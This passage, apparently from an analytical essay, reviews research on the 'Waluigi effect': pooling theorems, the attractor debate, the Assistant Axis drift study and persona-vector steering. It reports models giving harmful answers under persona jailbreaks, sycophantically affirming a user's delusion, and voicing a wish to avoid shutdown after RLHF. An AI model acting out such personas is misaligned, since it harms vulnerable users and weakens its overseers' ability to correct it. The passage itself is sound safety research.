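Here o is an outcome, the weights β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This suits neural networks, because the last step in a language model turns each token's score into a probability, and adding scores amounts to multiplying probabilities.

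The choice between adding and pooling changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose the luigi has a 1 per cent chance of praising croissants, a 90 per cent chance of denouncing them and a 9 per cent chance of changing the subject. For the waluigi, the figures are 81, 10 and 9 per cent. With equal weights, adding gives a 41 per cent chance of praise. Pooling gives about 19 per cent, because a very low probability for one member greatly reduces the combined probability, even if the other member's is high.

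Lee and colleagues look for combinations in which each agent expects to do at least as well under the pooled distribution as under its own. They prove that addition can never make any member better off without making another worse off, and they compare it to choosing one member at random as dictator. But that is very close to the usual picture of a simulator, in which the model draws one character from the mixture and continues as that character. Their weights also serve a different purpose from those in the Alice example, which changed by Bayes' rule after each answer. The paper therefore supports a theory related to Nardo's, but not quite the same one. Nardo's post is compatible with both, since at one point it describes averaging the characters' scores, which amounts to logarithmic pooling.

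### When the waluigi has to grow

Theorem 19 in the paper concerns what happens when the luigi's weight increases while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same. Lee and colleagues give each component a log profile, which is its log-probability for each outcome minus the average of those log-probabilities under the pooled model. The profile's norm is a standard deviation and measures how strong the component's preferences are. The inner product of two profiles is a covariance and measures how far the two components' preferences agree. A component is "anti-aligned" if its profile has a negative inner product with the luigi's. If only one component is anti-aligned, it is the waluigi.

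For small changes in the weights, the change in the model's log-probabilities is approximately the sum of the profiles, each multiplied by the change in its weight. Call this overall change ΔL, and suppose that its norm may not exceed some limit ε. A standard inequality then says that the inner product of ΔL with the luigi's profile can be no larger than ε times the luigi's norm. Written out, with v for a profile, Δβ for a change in weight and the small remainder ignored, this is

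Δβ(luigi) · ‖v(luigi)‖² + sum over the others of Δβ · ⟨v, v(luigi)⟩ ≤ ε · ‖v(luigi)‖

Suppose the luigi's weight goes up by 0.1 and its norm is 2. The first term is then 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. If the permitted change is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, so the other components have to cancel at least 0.3. If the waluigi's inner product with the luigi is −1.5 and the waluigi does all of the cancelling, its weight must go up by at least 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, which is twice the luigi's increase.

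If the permitted change is 0.3 instead, the right-hand side is 0.6. The luigi's 0.4 is already below that limit, so nothing has to cancel it and the theorem doesn't constrain the waluigi. In this example, the theorem constrains it only when the permitted change is below 0.2.

A developer who trains a chatbot to be helpful usually wants its behaviour to change a good deal. Lee and colleagues reply that fine-tuning often penalises moving too far from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They show that for small changes this divergence is about half the square of the norm of ΔL. The limit of 0.2 in the example corresponds to a divergence of about 0.02, and a limit of 0.05 to about 0.001. The paper reports no experiments to test whether real fine-tuning stays within such limits.

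The theorem also doesn't establish the Waluigi effect by itself. If the overall behaviour has hardly changed, the chatbot can't have become much nastier. With a permitted change of 0.05, the probability of a bad reply could rise from 1 per cent to roughly 1.5 per cent at most. The waluigi has gained weight, but mostly to offset the luigi's gain. Nardo claimed that the opposite behaviour becomes easier to elicit, which depends on how the model responds to a later prompt. The theorem covers a single step in a single context, so it would need an additional argument to show this.

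### A special case that nothing satisfies

The conditions in the version of Theorem 19 that mentions a single waluigi also prevent the waluigi from gaining weight. This version assumes that the waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and that no aligned component loses weight. The paper counts every component with an inner product of zero or more as aligned, so each component is either aligned or the waluigi. The theorem also requires the weight changes to add up to zero, since the weights must still total 1 afterwards.

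Under these conditions, the waluigi cannot gain weight. If the luigi gains 0.1 and no other aligned component loses any weight, the waluigi must lose at least 0.1. Removing that weight pushes the model further in the luigi's direction, so the left-hand side of the inequality becomes at least 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.55, which exceeds the permitted 0.1. No set of weight changes meets all the conditions, so this part of the theorem is only vacuously true. The longer version in the appendix has the same wording.

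The condition should apply only to components that have a positive inner product with the luigi. In the general inequality, a component's loss of weight is multiplied by its inner product with the luigi, so a component with an inner product of zero can lose weight without affecting the inequality. A component that gives every possible reply the same probability would be one example. If it loses 0.3 while the luigi gains 0.1 and the waluigi gains 0.2, the weights still sum to 1 and the lower bound on the waluigi still holds.

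Even then, the result holds only if components that resemble the luigi can't shrink instead. Suppose the model has another such component, whose inner product with the luigi is 3. If that component loses 0.1 in weight, it cancels 0.3 and the waluigi doesn't need to grow. In general, the theorem shows that if one component gains weight and the whole barely changes, then components that resemble it must shrink or components that oppose it must grow. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that a luigi always brings a waluigi with it.

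### Whether the components are really there

The framework also makes Nardo's problem of non-uniqueness easier to see. By Theorem 11, any model with no zero probabilities can be split by logarithmic pooling into any number of different components, from two upwards. For example, one component can be made by multiplying the model's probabilities for all replies that praise croissants by 100 and then rescaling, and a second by dividing them by 100 and rescaling. Pooling the two components with equal weights gives back exactly the original model. A chatbot with no particular views on croissants can therefore be split into one component that favors them and one that disfavors them.

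By Theorem 12, one can even fix any component in advance, such as a pirate, and find two others that combine with it to give the model. That a decomposition includes a waluigi is therefore no evidence that the model contains one. "The waluigi's weight went up" also has no definite meaning until someone has said which decomposition is right.

Lee and colleagues draw practical advice from the framework in Theorem 21, which they call "Waluigi shattering". They claim that bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the luigi alone. A developer can adjust the model only in certain directions. For a given size of permitted change, the largest possible reduction depends on how closely some combination of these directions matches the direction that makes bad outcomes less likely, and an extra direction can improve the match. If the old directions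 contribute 0.03 and the new one adds 0.04 at right angles to them, the total is 0.05 by Pythagoras' theorem. A permitted change of 0.05 could then lower the probability of a bad outcome by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.15.

There is a gain only if the waluigi's direction is new. The proof in the appendix includes this condition, but the theorem in the main text omits it. The proof also requires the new part of the direction to have some connection with the bad outcomes. The waluigi of Theorem 19 can't be new in this sense, because it is already one of the model's components and so its direction is available from the start. Bringing out a waluigi would presumably also use up some of the permitted change, which the comparison leaves out. Any other new direction with the same connection to bad outcomes would work just as well, so the theorem is mainly about the advantage of having more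 ways to adjust a model.

Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that eliciting a luigi "induces an antagonistic counterpart", but they are more careful in the paper itself. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. The analysis assumes a finite set of outcomes and small changes. "Luigi", "Waluigi" and "persona" are only "heuristic names" for components of the probability model, and these components need not be interpretable by people or correspond to any circuit in the network. The results apply if such components exist.

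An experimenter could make this conditional claim testable by identifying the components before training, with a method that doesn't depend on the theory. That might mean measuring the patterns of internal activity that accompany polite and hostile replies. The experimenter would then train the model under a strict limit on overall change and measure the same patterns again. If the polite pattern grew stronger, no similar pattern weakened and the hostile pattern stayed the same, the idea that a luigi must bring a waluigi with it would be wrong for that model. The algebra would still be correct, but it would describe different components from the ones the experimenter had found.

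## Do conversations fall into the inverted character and stay there?

According to Nardo's attractor conjecture, a user who keeps talking to a well-behaved chatbot will eventually be talking to the waluigi, even without provoking it, and the waluigi will tend to stay. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to move into and then stay in, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* proposes the conjecture tentatively and supports it with a theoretical argument and observations of Bing Chat. One alarmed reader asked whether ChatGPT would spontaneously turn into DAN, a rule-breaking character that users were then creating with a long prompt, if the conversation went on long enough.

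### One revealing line

The argument depends on a waluigi being able to say anything the luigi would say, as well as things the luigi never would. If Bob keeps denouncing croissants, he could therefore still be either character, but if he once declares that he loves them, he can't be the sincere croissant hater. Nardo thinks this is permanent, because nothing Bob says later can change the fact that a sincere croissant hater would not have said that.

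Every reply has some chance of containing such a declaration, and no single reply could rule out the waluigi in the same way. Nardo concludes that the longer a conversation runs, the more likely it is to end with the waluigi.

Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this doesn't follow. A small chance at every step adds up to certainty only if the chance doesn't shrink, and here it shrinks because each line without a revelation is some evidence that there is nothing to reveal. Vivek Hebbar, another AI researcher, gave an example in which the luigi always says A, the waluigi says A or B with equal chance, and the model starts with equal weight on the two characters.

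Each A doubles the odds in the luigi's favour, because the luigi always says A and the waluigi says it only half the time. After ten As, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025. The chance that the next line is a B has fallen from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2,050. At the start, the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half, even if the conversation never ends. Another commenter worked through a similar case and found that updating the characters' weights after every line gives the same result as picking one character at the start and sticking with it.

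In this example, long conversations are safer. About 99.9% of the conversations that ever contain a B have one within the first ten lines.

The example also shows the error in Nardo's claim that no behaviour is likely for a luigi but very unlikely for a waluigi. The claim holds for any single line, but this luigi is certain to produce ten As in a row, while this waluigi has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Nardo had linked the argument to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. Here it is one bit per line if the luigi is speaking and infinite if the waluigi is, because the luigi can never produce a B. Evidence for the luigi builds slowly, but it can become strong over a long conversation.

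### A memory of ten lines

Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski defended Nardo by pointing out that a language model can use only a limited part of a long conversation. Suppose its context window holds ten lines. However long the waluigi has behaved, the context contains at most ten As, so the waluigi's probability stops falling at 1 in 1,025. Each further line then has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B, so a B is certain to come eventually, after about 2,050 further lines on average.

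Shlomi added the assumption that a waluigi who has said B keeps saying B, because he no longer has any reason to pretend. Ten lines later the window contains only Bs, and the luigi cannot return. A single line is enough evidence for the waluigi and fits in any window, but the evidence for the luigi consists of many small pieces, most of which no longer fit.

This repairs the argument, but the numbers depend heavily on how often the waluigi says B. With a memory of twenty lines instead of ten, the average wait for a B rises to about 2.1 million lines, far longer than any conversation with a chatbot. If the waluigi says B only once in 1,000 lines, a longer memory hardly helps, because twenty As are almost no evidence against him. The wait is then about 2,010 lines with the shorter memory and 2,020 with the longer one. The result also depends on which lines leave the window. If a chatbot's software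 keeps the operator's instructions at the top and discards only the oldest messages below them, any evidence for the luigi in those instructions stays in the window.

One reader doubted that limited memory could be the main cause, since waluigis seemed to appear much sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window would suggest. Another had never seen one appear and suspected that people were picking out the quick cases. Nardo answered that a waluigi can appear immediately even with unlimited memory, and that the limit is needed only to explain why a conversation can get stuck with the waluigi but not with the luigi.

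### What Nardo conceded

Nardo told Gao and Hebbar that they might be right about the maths, and later called the original argument "sloppy". Nardo agreed that with unlimited memory and perfect Bayesian updating, the expected weight of each character stays the same from one line to the next. In Hebbar's example, the waluigi starts with a weight of 1/2. The next line is B one time in four, which raises that weight to 1, and A three times in four, which lowers it to 1/3, so the average is still 1/2.

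Nardo also wondered whether "attractor" was the wrong word. The point was that the luigi's weight grows slowly and can fall again, while the waluigi's can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. Even for a model with limited memory, Nardo wrote, the change to a waluigi is not inevitable, because a conversation can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

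*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which Nardo posted later the same month, defines an absorbing set as a group of texts that the model is unlikely to leave once it has entered. It states that waluigis are neither the only absorbing sets nor the likeliest ones, and a page filled with "the dog and the dog and" is another example. The post retains the conjecture, illustrating it with a toy model in which the waluigi keeps printing unfriendly tokens once there is one in the window, so every conversation ends in unfriendliness. It also argues that a longer window makes such states harder to leave, because more text makes the model more confident about who is speaking. If so, a longer window would make the waluigi appear later but persist for longer.

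A commenter on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* objected to the word "forever". The last step in a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it is always possible for a waluigi to switch back. The toy model's conclusion depends on assuming that it can't.

### Two rates

Allowing for recovery changes the result a good deal. In the long run, the share of lines spoken by the inverted character is

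share = rate of falling in / (rate of falling in + rate of returning)

How much of the time the inverted character is present depends on the rate of return as well as the rate of falling in. Shlomi and Demski's figure of 1 in 2,050, or about 0.05 per cent per line, can serve as the rate of falling in, while the rates of return here are invented for illustration. If the luigi has a 1 per cent chance of returning at each line, the inverted character is present about 5 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it is present about 83 per cent of the time.

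The dispute therefore depends on these two rates, and neither follows from the fact that a waluigi can imitate a luigi. Commenters under Nardo's post tried to guess the rate of return from fiction, and they disagreed. One thought returning was hard because characters in stories rarely go from good to bad and then to good again. The same commenter added that a short memory could help, because once the good beginning has left the context window, the conversation only has to continue as a story in which a bad character turns good, which is more common. Another listed examples, including the supervillains in *Megamind* and *Despicable Me*. A third replied that truly deceptive characters rarely reform without a long character arc, which a chatbot is unlikely to go through between two messages. Someone else pointed out that most authors write inconsistent characters.

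These guesses are about novels and films. A chatbot that has learned from many transcripts of assistants could have quite different rates.

### Did Bing ever become polite again?

As evidence, Nardo wrote that in the Bing Chat examples Hubinger had collected, the chatbot switches to being rude or rebellious, but "we never observe" it switching back. Nardo's explanation was that polite people are always polite, while rude people are "sometimes rude and sometimes polite".

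That explanation fits the observation badly. If rude people are sometimes polite, an exposed waluigi should still give a polite reply now and then, so the theory doesn't predict a complete absence of polite replies. Nardo can predict that absence only by adding Shlomi's assumption that an exposed waluigi stops pretending. Without it, a polite reply after a rude one could come from a returning luigi or from a waluigi who has resumed his act, and the transcript would look the same either way.

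The way people collected the examples also favours the claim. A tester who has just received a threat takes a screenshot and posts it, and anything the chatbot wrote afterwards is lost. In the quarrel over *Avatar*, which Nardo singles out, the user kept arguing and never asked for anything else. In Roose's longer transcript, the chatbot became polite again twice, so it is too strong to say that Bing Chat in general never switches back. The second return was brief, however, so the transcript doesn't show a stable recovery.

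A commenter on Nardo's post had looked at other Bing conversations and found that the chatbot sometimes went back to stock replies, though not immediately. It would apologize for not knowing how to discuss a topic, for example, and the user had to coax the shadow self out again. The same commenter tried Nardo's Chad McCool jailbreak on ChatGPT and got one harmful answer, but further requests brought back the well-behaved assistant. The commenter hadn't tested this rigorously, but another commenter, who had used *Star Trek*'s Picard as an example, also found that ChatGPT tended to return to its default unless the user kept working against it.

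In another of the Picard commenter's tests, ChatGPT continued a story about an AI, which often took over the world by force. About half the time, the AI became benevolent around the thirtieth event. The commenter concluded that models move in and out of villainous characters fairly often, that RLHF makes them more likely to move out, and that the assistant is itself a strong attractor.

Nardo replied that RLHF had given ChatGPT a circuit that detects "naughty questions" and another that breaks character and resets. Another reader pointed out that nobody had found such circuits. Nardo also asked how anyone could know that a Chad who refuses a second request is a luigi rather than a waluigi who has gone back to deceiving people. The first commenter was about 90 per cent confident that he was a luigi, because nearly all of ChatGPT's behaviour looks like a helpful assistant. But if a deceptive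 waluigi can also refuse, no behaviour could count as a recovery, and it would be impossible to measure from text how often the luigi returns.

### An axis for being the Assistant

One way around this is to examine the model's internal activity as well as its replies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this with three models whose parameters are public: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know where the trained assistant lies among the characters a model can play, and whether that position shifts during a conversation.

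Lu and colleagues first listed 275 roles, from *consultant* and *reviewer* to *ghost*, *trickster* and *hive*. For each role they wrote five system prompts and paired each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked whether each reply was in character. For the replies that passed, they averaged the numbers that the network computes in one of its middle layers as it produces each token. This gave a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each role. They did the same for the model's replies as its ordinary self.

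Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar main direction in all three models. Analysts, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and bohemians were towards the other. The default assistant was 0.03 from the analysts' end, on a scale where the outermost roles are at 0 and 1. On the other leading directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

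Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the model's average activity as the default assistant minus its average activity when fully playing a role. Any later reply can be placed on this axis, and a lower position means the model's activity looks less like that of its usual assistant.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they pushed the models along it by adding its direction to the models' internal activity. When they told an unaltered Qwen to act as a software debugger and then asked its name, it said it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. A harder push produced mystical or theatrical language in all three models. Pushing toward the assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them an evil persona.

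The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive work such as therapy or consulting, and less often with a religious purpose. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that assistant training refines a character the model could already represent.

### Which conversations cause drift

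To see how a model's position changes over a conversation, Lu and colleagues had a second model (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5) play the user, with invented backgrounds and topics. A person checked that the transcripts read naturally. The conversations ran for up to 15 turns and covered four subjects, with 100 conversations per subject for each pair of models. The target model had no system prompt, so there was no written rule for an inverted character to break.

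In conversations about coding and writing, the models moved only slightly and stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they drifted well outside it. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users. Within 15 turns, the subject of a conversation mattered much more than its length. These conversations are too short to rule out a slow fall like the one in Shlomi and Demski's example, which takes thousands of lines, but they count against the idea that models soon leave the assistant's normal range in ordinary conversations.

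Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the model's position from the text of the user's latest message. Depending on the model, the message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was already. If a waluigi were a strong attractor, the earlier position should matter a great deal, because a model that had fallen into it would stay there whatever the user wrote next. As Lu and colleagues note, the evidence is indirect, since each message also depends on the conversation so far. Predicting the position from both the latest message and the previous position would better separate their effects.

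The position fell most when users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or confided something painful. Clear tasks, technical questions, editing and practical how-to questions kept the model near the assistant. Roose's evening with Sydney fits this pattern quite well, since questions about its shadow self and its feelings brought out strange replies, and a question about rakes briefly brought back the search assistant. Bing Chat was a different model with different training, so this is only a resemblance, but it suggests that Sydney's character depended more on what Roose had just written than on any lasting change.

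Models can also drift from a character that a system prompt assigns. Lu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who found that models keep to such a character noticeably less well after only a few turns. Li and colleagues attributed this to "attention decay", in which the network gives less and less weight to the system prompt even though the prompt is still in the context window. This explains how a character could fade without an opposite one replacing it.

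### Whether the models came back

In the clearest case of recovery, a user jailbroke Qwen by telling it to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its position on the axis dropped as it complied with a series of unethical requests. It dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen answered several questions like this, its position was back in the assistant's normal range. The user then asked about getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

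Lu and colleagues call this evidence of "an Assistant attractor", which is almost the reverse of Nardo's conjecture. But the recovery was only partial. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of harmful questions, whereas here Qwen complied half the time even though its position looked normal. The broker's instructions and earlier answers were still in the conversation and probably had an effect. Nardo would expect that, since a revealing line should count as evidence as long as it is in the context window. However, Nardo would also expect the luigi to be gone, and it returned in half of the runs.

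In other conversations the model didn't return to the assistant character. One simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were discovering something important. Qwen was cautious at first, but its position fell as the user kept pressing, and it stayed low. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user wasn't losing touch with reality. As in the quarrel over *Avatar*, the user never changed the subject, so we can't tell whether a question about a spreadsheet would have brought the assistant character back.

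The drift in these cases was mostly gradual, over many turns, whereas Nardo describes a sudden change in which a single line reveals the waluigi. The averages over 100 conversations are consistent with both, because sudden drops at different moments would also average out to a gradual decline. The individual conversations are better evidence for a gradual change, but Lu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

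### Limiting the drift

If low positions on the axis cause bad behaviour, keeping the model from reaching them should help. Lu and colleagues do this with a method they call activation capping. At each token, a program checks the position of the model's activity on the axis. If it is below a chosen minimum, the program adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring it up to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, activity at 3 moves to 5 and activity at 7 stays at 7. They set the minimum near the assistant's average position and applied the method in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

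Capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, those jailbreaks had worked 65 to 88 per cent of the time, so on these figures more than a quarter of attempts would still succeed. Lu and colleagues also replayed the conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages but with capping applied. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion. Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but in the replay it flagged the danger and suggested contact with other people.

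This is good evidence that position on the axis affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it. But the 60 per cent figure comes from single jailbreak prompts, and the evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a handful of replays. In all the long conversations Lu and colleagues measured, the users were simulated or deliberately provocative, and none of the three models was a frontier model or trained to reason at length before answering.

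### The opposite of the assistant, or just something else

Nardo's conjecture is about the inverted character, so drift supports it only if the models drift toward an inversion. The Assistant Axis can't show this directly, because Lu and colleagues defined it by subtracting the average of many roles from the assistant. Its far end therefore represents being some other character, including a harmless one. An *angel* and a *demon* are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon.

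Models that had moved away from the assistant persona were more likely to behave badly, but the link was moderate. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. The correlation between a model's distance from the assistant persona and harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. They interpret this to mean that leaving the assistant persona "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits. The model could become a waluigi, but it could also become a poet, a ghost or a software developer.

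The characters in the worst conversations weren't full inversions either. Qwen told one isolated user that it would always be there and would never ask the user to change, and it did not encourage contact with anyone else. It was warm, attentive and eager to please, as developers train assistants to be. It did harm, like the covertly hostile therapist in *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, but it showed no sign of a hidden aim. It agreed with a vulnerable person until the agreement became dangerous, much as Sydney's friendliness toward Roose turned into a declaration of love.

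Such a character keeps most of the assistant's traits, exaggerates one or two, and loses the judgement that restrained them. It is closer to the assistant-like characters that the bit-count argument allows than to Nardo's rebel. A researcher looking for a true inversion would have to measure warmth, honesty and harmlessness separately throughout the same conversation, because a single position on the Assistant Axis can't distinguish a model that has reversed all three from one that has reversed only harmlessness.

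## Does training toward a trait make its opposite easier to reach?

Lu and colleagues studied models that developers had already trained as assistants. Their results show that such models can still become harmful, but not whether the training made this more likely. The two claims are easy to confuse because a successful jailbreak seems to support both. Suppose a set of prompts gets hostile replies from a model 30 times in 100 before politeness training and 10 times in 100 afterwards. The training has made hostility harder to elicit, though someone who saw only the trained model could still collect plenty of screenshots of it. The Waluigi effect is the claim that training raises the rate of hostile replies, so testing it requires measuring the same model before and after training.

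### The experiment Nardo cited

When cfoster0 asked how RLHF could strengthen deceptive characters, Nardo pointed to experiments that Ethan Perez and colleagues had published in December 2022. For each trait they tested, a language model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree or disagree with, and people checked the quality of the statements. The researchers then asked the model being tested whether it would make each statement itself. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for instance on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid shutdown.

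This comparison covered different amounts of training, as a test of the Waluigi effect requires. But it measured what an assistant says about itself when asked directly, not how hard a user has to work to turn it into another character. A model could express a stronger wish to survive and also become harder to jailbreak. A wish to survive also isn't clearly the opposite of what the raters rewarded, since a character devoted to helping people might object to shutdown because it could no longer help them.

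Frank answers are also odd evidence for deception, because Nardo's waluigi hides its aims from the raters and would presumably deny any wish to survive. The experiments are a good reason to worry that RLHF changes a model's stated preferences in ways nobody intended, but they don't test Nardo's claim about inversion.

### Turning a trait into a direction

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues presented a way to measure and adjust a trait inside the network. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

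The method starts with pairs of opposed system prompts. In one pair that *Steering at the Source* (2026) reproduces, the first prompt tells the model to manipulate people and prioritise cruelty, and the second tells it to prioritise kindness. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that clearly show the intended character. As with the Assistant Axis, the persona vector is the difference between two averages of the network's activity at one layer:

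v = average activity in evil answers − average activity in harmless answers

If the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 5) in the evil answers and (1, 5) in the harmless ones, the vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activity while the model writes makes its replies more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so.

Chen and colleagues also found that steering a model toward a bad trait during fine-tuning can reduce how much of the trait it learns, a method they called preventative steering. Fine-tuning on sycophantic examples normally makes a model sycophantic, but when they added the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, the model picked up less of the trait and lost little general ability. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes a version that adds the vector to the network's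 activations throughout fine-tuning, with a strength of zero giving ordinary fine-tuning.

A simple explanation for why this works is that the vector supplies part of the trait that the parameters would otherwise have to learn. In made-up units, if fitting the examples takes 10 units of sycophancy and the vector supplies 8, training has to build only 2 into the parameters, and those 2 remain when the vector is removed. The model learns less of the bad trait rather than flipping to its opposite, so the method only superficially resembles the suggestion from Nardo's readers to train a model to be bad and then bring out its good opposite.

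### How much a minus sign proves

A vector that leads to evil in one direction and harmlessness in the other is weaker support than it seems for the bit-count argument, in which little more than a sign separates the luigi from the waluigi. The opposition comes partly from the method, because subtracting one average from another always gives a direction with two ends. A researcher could make a vector from librarians to pirates the same way, and it would not show that every librarian character has a hidden pirate side.

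The experiments show that the direction also works on questions the researchers didn't use to find it. Someone who can edit a network's activity can get the opposite of a trait just by reversing the direction's sign. But most users can't do this and have to find words that have the same effect.

It also matters when the direction appears. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for it in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer has published copies saved throughout pre-training. A base model isn't trained to follow a system prompt, so they wrote descriptions of a character called Alex, who means to cause harm, and had the model continue from situations such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

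Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. The vector for evil was among the early ones, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to evil being simple and common online, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The vectors kept changing after they appeared, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished chat model.

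This undermines part of the bit-count argument, which holds that the developer does nearly all the work of finding the waluigi while finding the luigi. OLMo-3 developed a direction for evil during pre-training, long before anyone trained it as an assistant. Choosing the sign of that direction already took few bits, so the small number of bits can't show that assistant training made the opposite easier to reach.

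### Subtracting a personality

Researchers can also try to reverse a trait by editing a model's parameters directly. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for a high level and one for a low level of each of the Big Five personality traits. They trained each version on 10,000 dialogues expressing that level of the trait. They subtracted the original model's parameters from those of each version, which gave ten personality vectors. Adding a vector to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned personality, so subtracting it might produce the opposite.

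To find out, they interviewed the altered models with a standard personality questionnaire, and a GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Original model | Fine-tuned to be low | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.06 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.02 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
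| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 1.33 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the score every time. For extraversion and neuroticism, it lowered the score further than fine-tuning the model to be low in the trait did. Subtracting a low-trait vector also lowered the score: all five scores in the last column are below those of the original model, although Sun and colleagues write that the subtraction raised them.

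A likely reason is that subtraction damaged the model's general ability to converse. Its answers afterward included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, and Sun and colleagues concluded that they had removed some of this ability along with the trait. A model that answers this way may score low on a trait whichever vector they subtracted. The gap between the last two columns is therefore a better measure of the reversal than the full drop from the original model. This gap ranges from 0.45 points for neuroticism to 1.40 for extraversion, and it combines the effects of both subtractions.

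Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, because all of them also encoded the same chatty style of dialogue. Training a model to be low in a trait therefore did not simply reverse the vector for being high in it, which would have given a similarity of −1.

### One model at several stages

OLMo-3 also allows something close to a before-and-after test, because its developer released a copy of the model from the end of each stage of assistant training. The first stage is fine-tuning on example dialogues. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The last is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

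Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model toward evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at each stage. They replaced the network's activity h with

h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the persona vector, ‖v‖ is its length, μ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c fixed, the push is the same fraction of the model's normal activity at every stage. They asked 20 neutral questions, collected ten answers to each, and had another model score the trait from 0 to 100. The result is the score with the push minus the score without it. If training toward harmlessness makes evil easier to reach, the same push should raise the score by more after the training than before.

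After fine-tuning on dialogues, the push had a stronger effect for evil, sycophancy and humour, but a weaker one for impoliteness. DPO then reduced its effect for evil and sycophancy, and the last stage made little further difference.

The result for impoliteness is the clearest evidence against Nardo's claim. The example dialogues were polite, so this stage trained the model directly toward politeness, and rudeness became harder to reach. The drop at the DPO stage is also evidence against the claim, since developers discourage harmful replies most directly in preference training.

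The earlier rise in evil looks more like a Waluigi effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute it to easier extraction, because a chat model plays an evil character more reliably when told to and so gives a cleaner vector. That could explain the rise when each model supplies its own vector. But they also mention a rise when discussing a test that used the base model's vectors at every stage, and easier extraction can't explain that one. The question format is another possible cause, because they tested the base model on descriptions of Alex and the later versions in an ordinary chat. Humour, which isn't really the opposite of a helpful assistant, also became easier to reach at this stage.

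The researchers repeated parts of the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe. Steering generally kept more of its effect after assistant training than it had in OLMo-3. The exception was the evil trait, whose vectors from before the 13-trillion-token point of pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

### When every character becomes easier to evoke

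A simultaneous rise in evil, sycophancy and humour would make sense if fine-tuning made a model respond more strongly to characters of all kinds. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* In their paper, a "persona" is a kind of person named in a prompt, such as an entrepreneur who is comfortable with risk. The model chooses between two answers, A and B, and the strength of the persona effect is the change in log p(A) − log p(B) when one attribute of the person changes.

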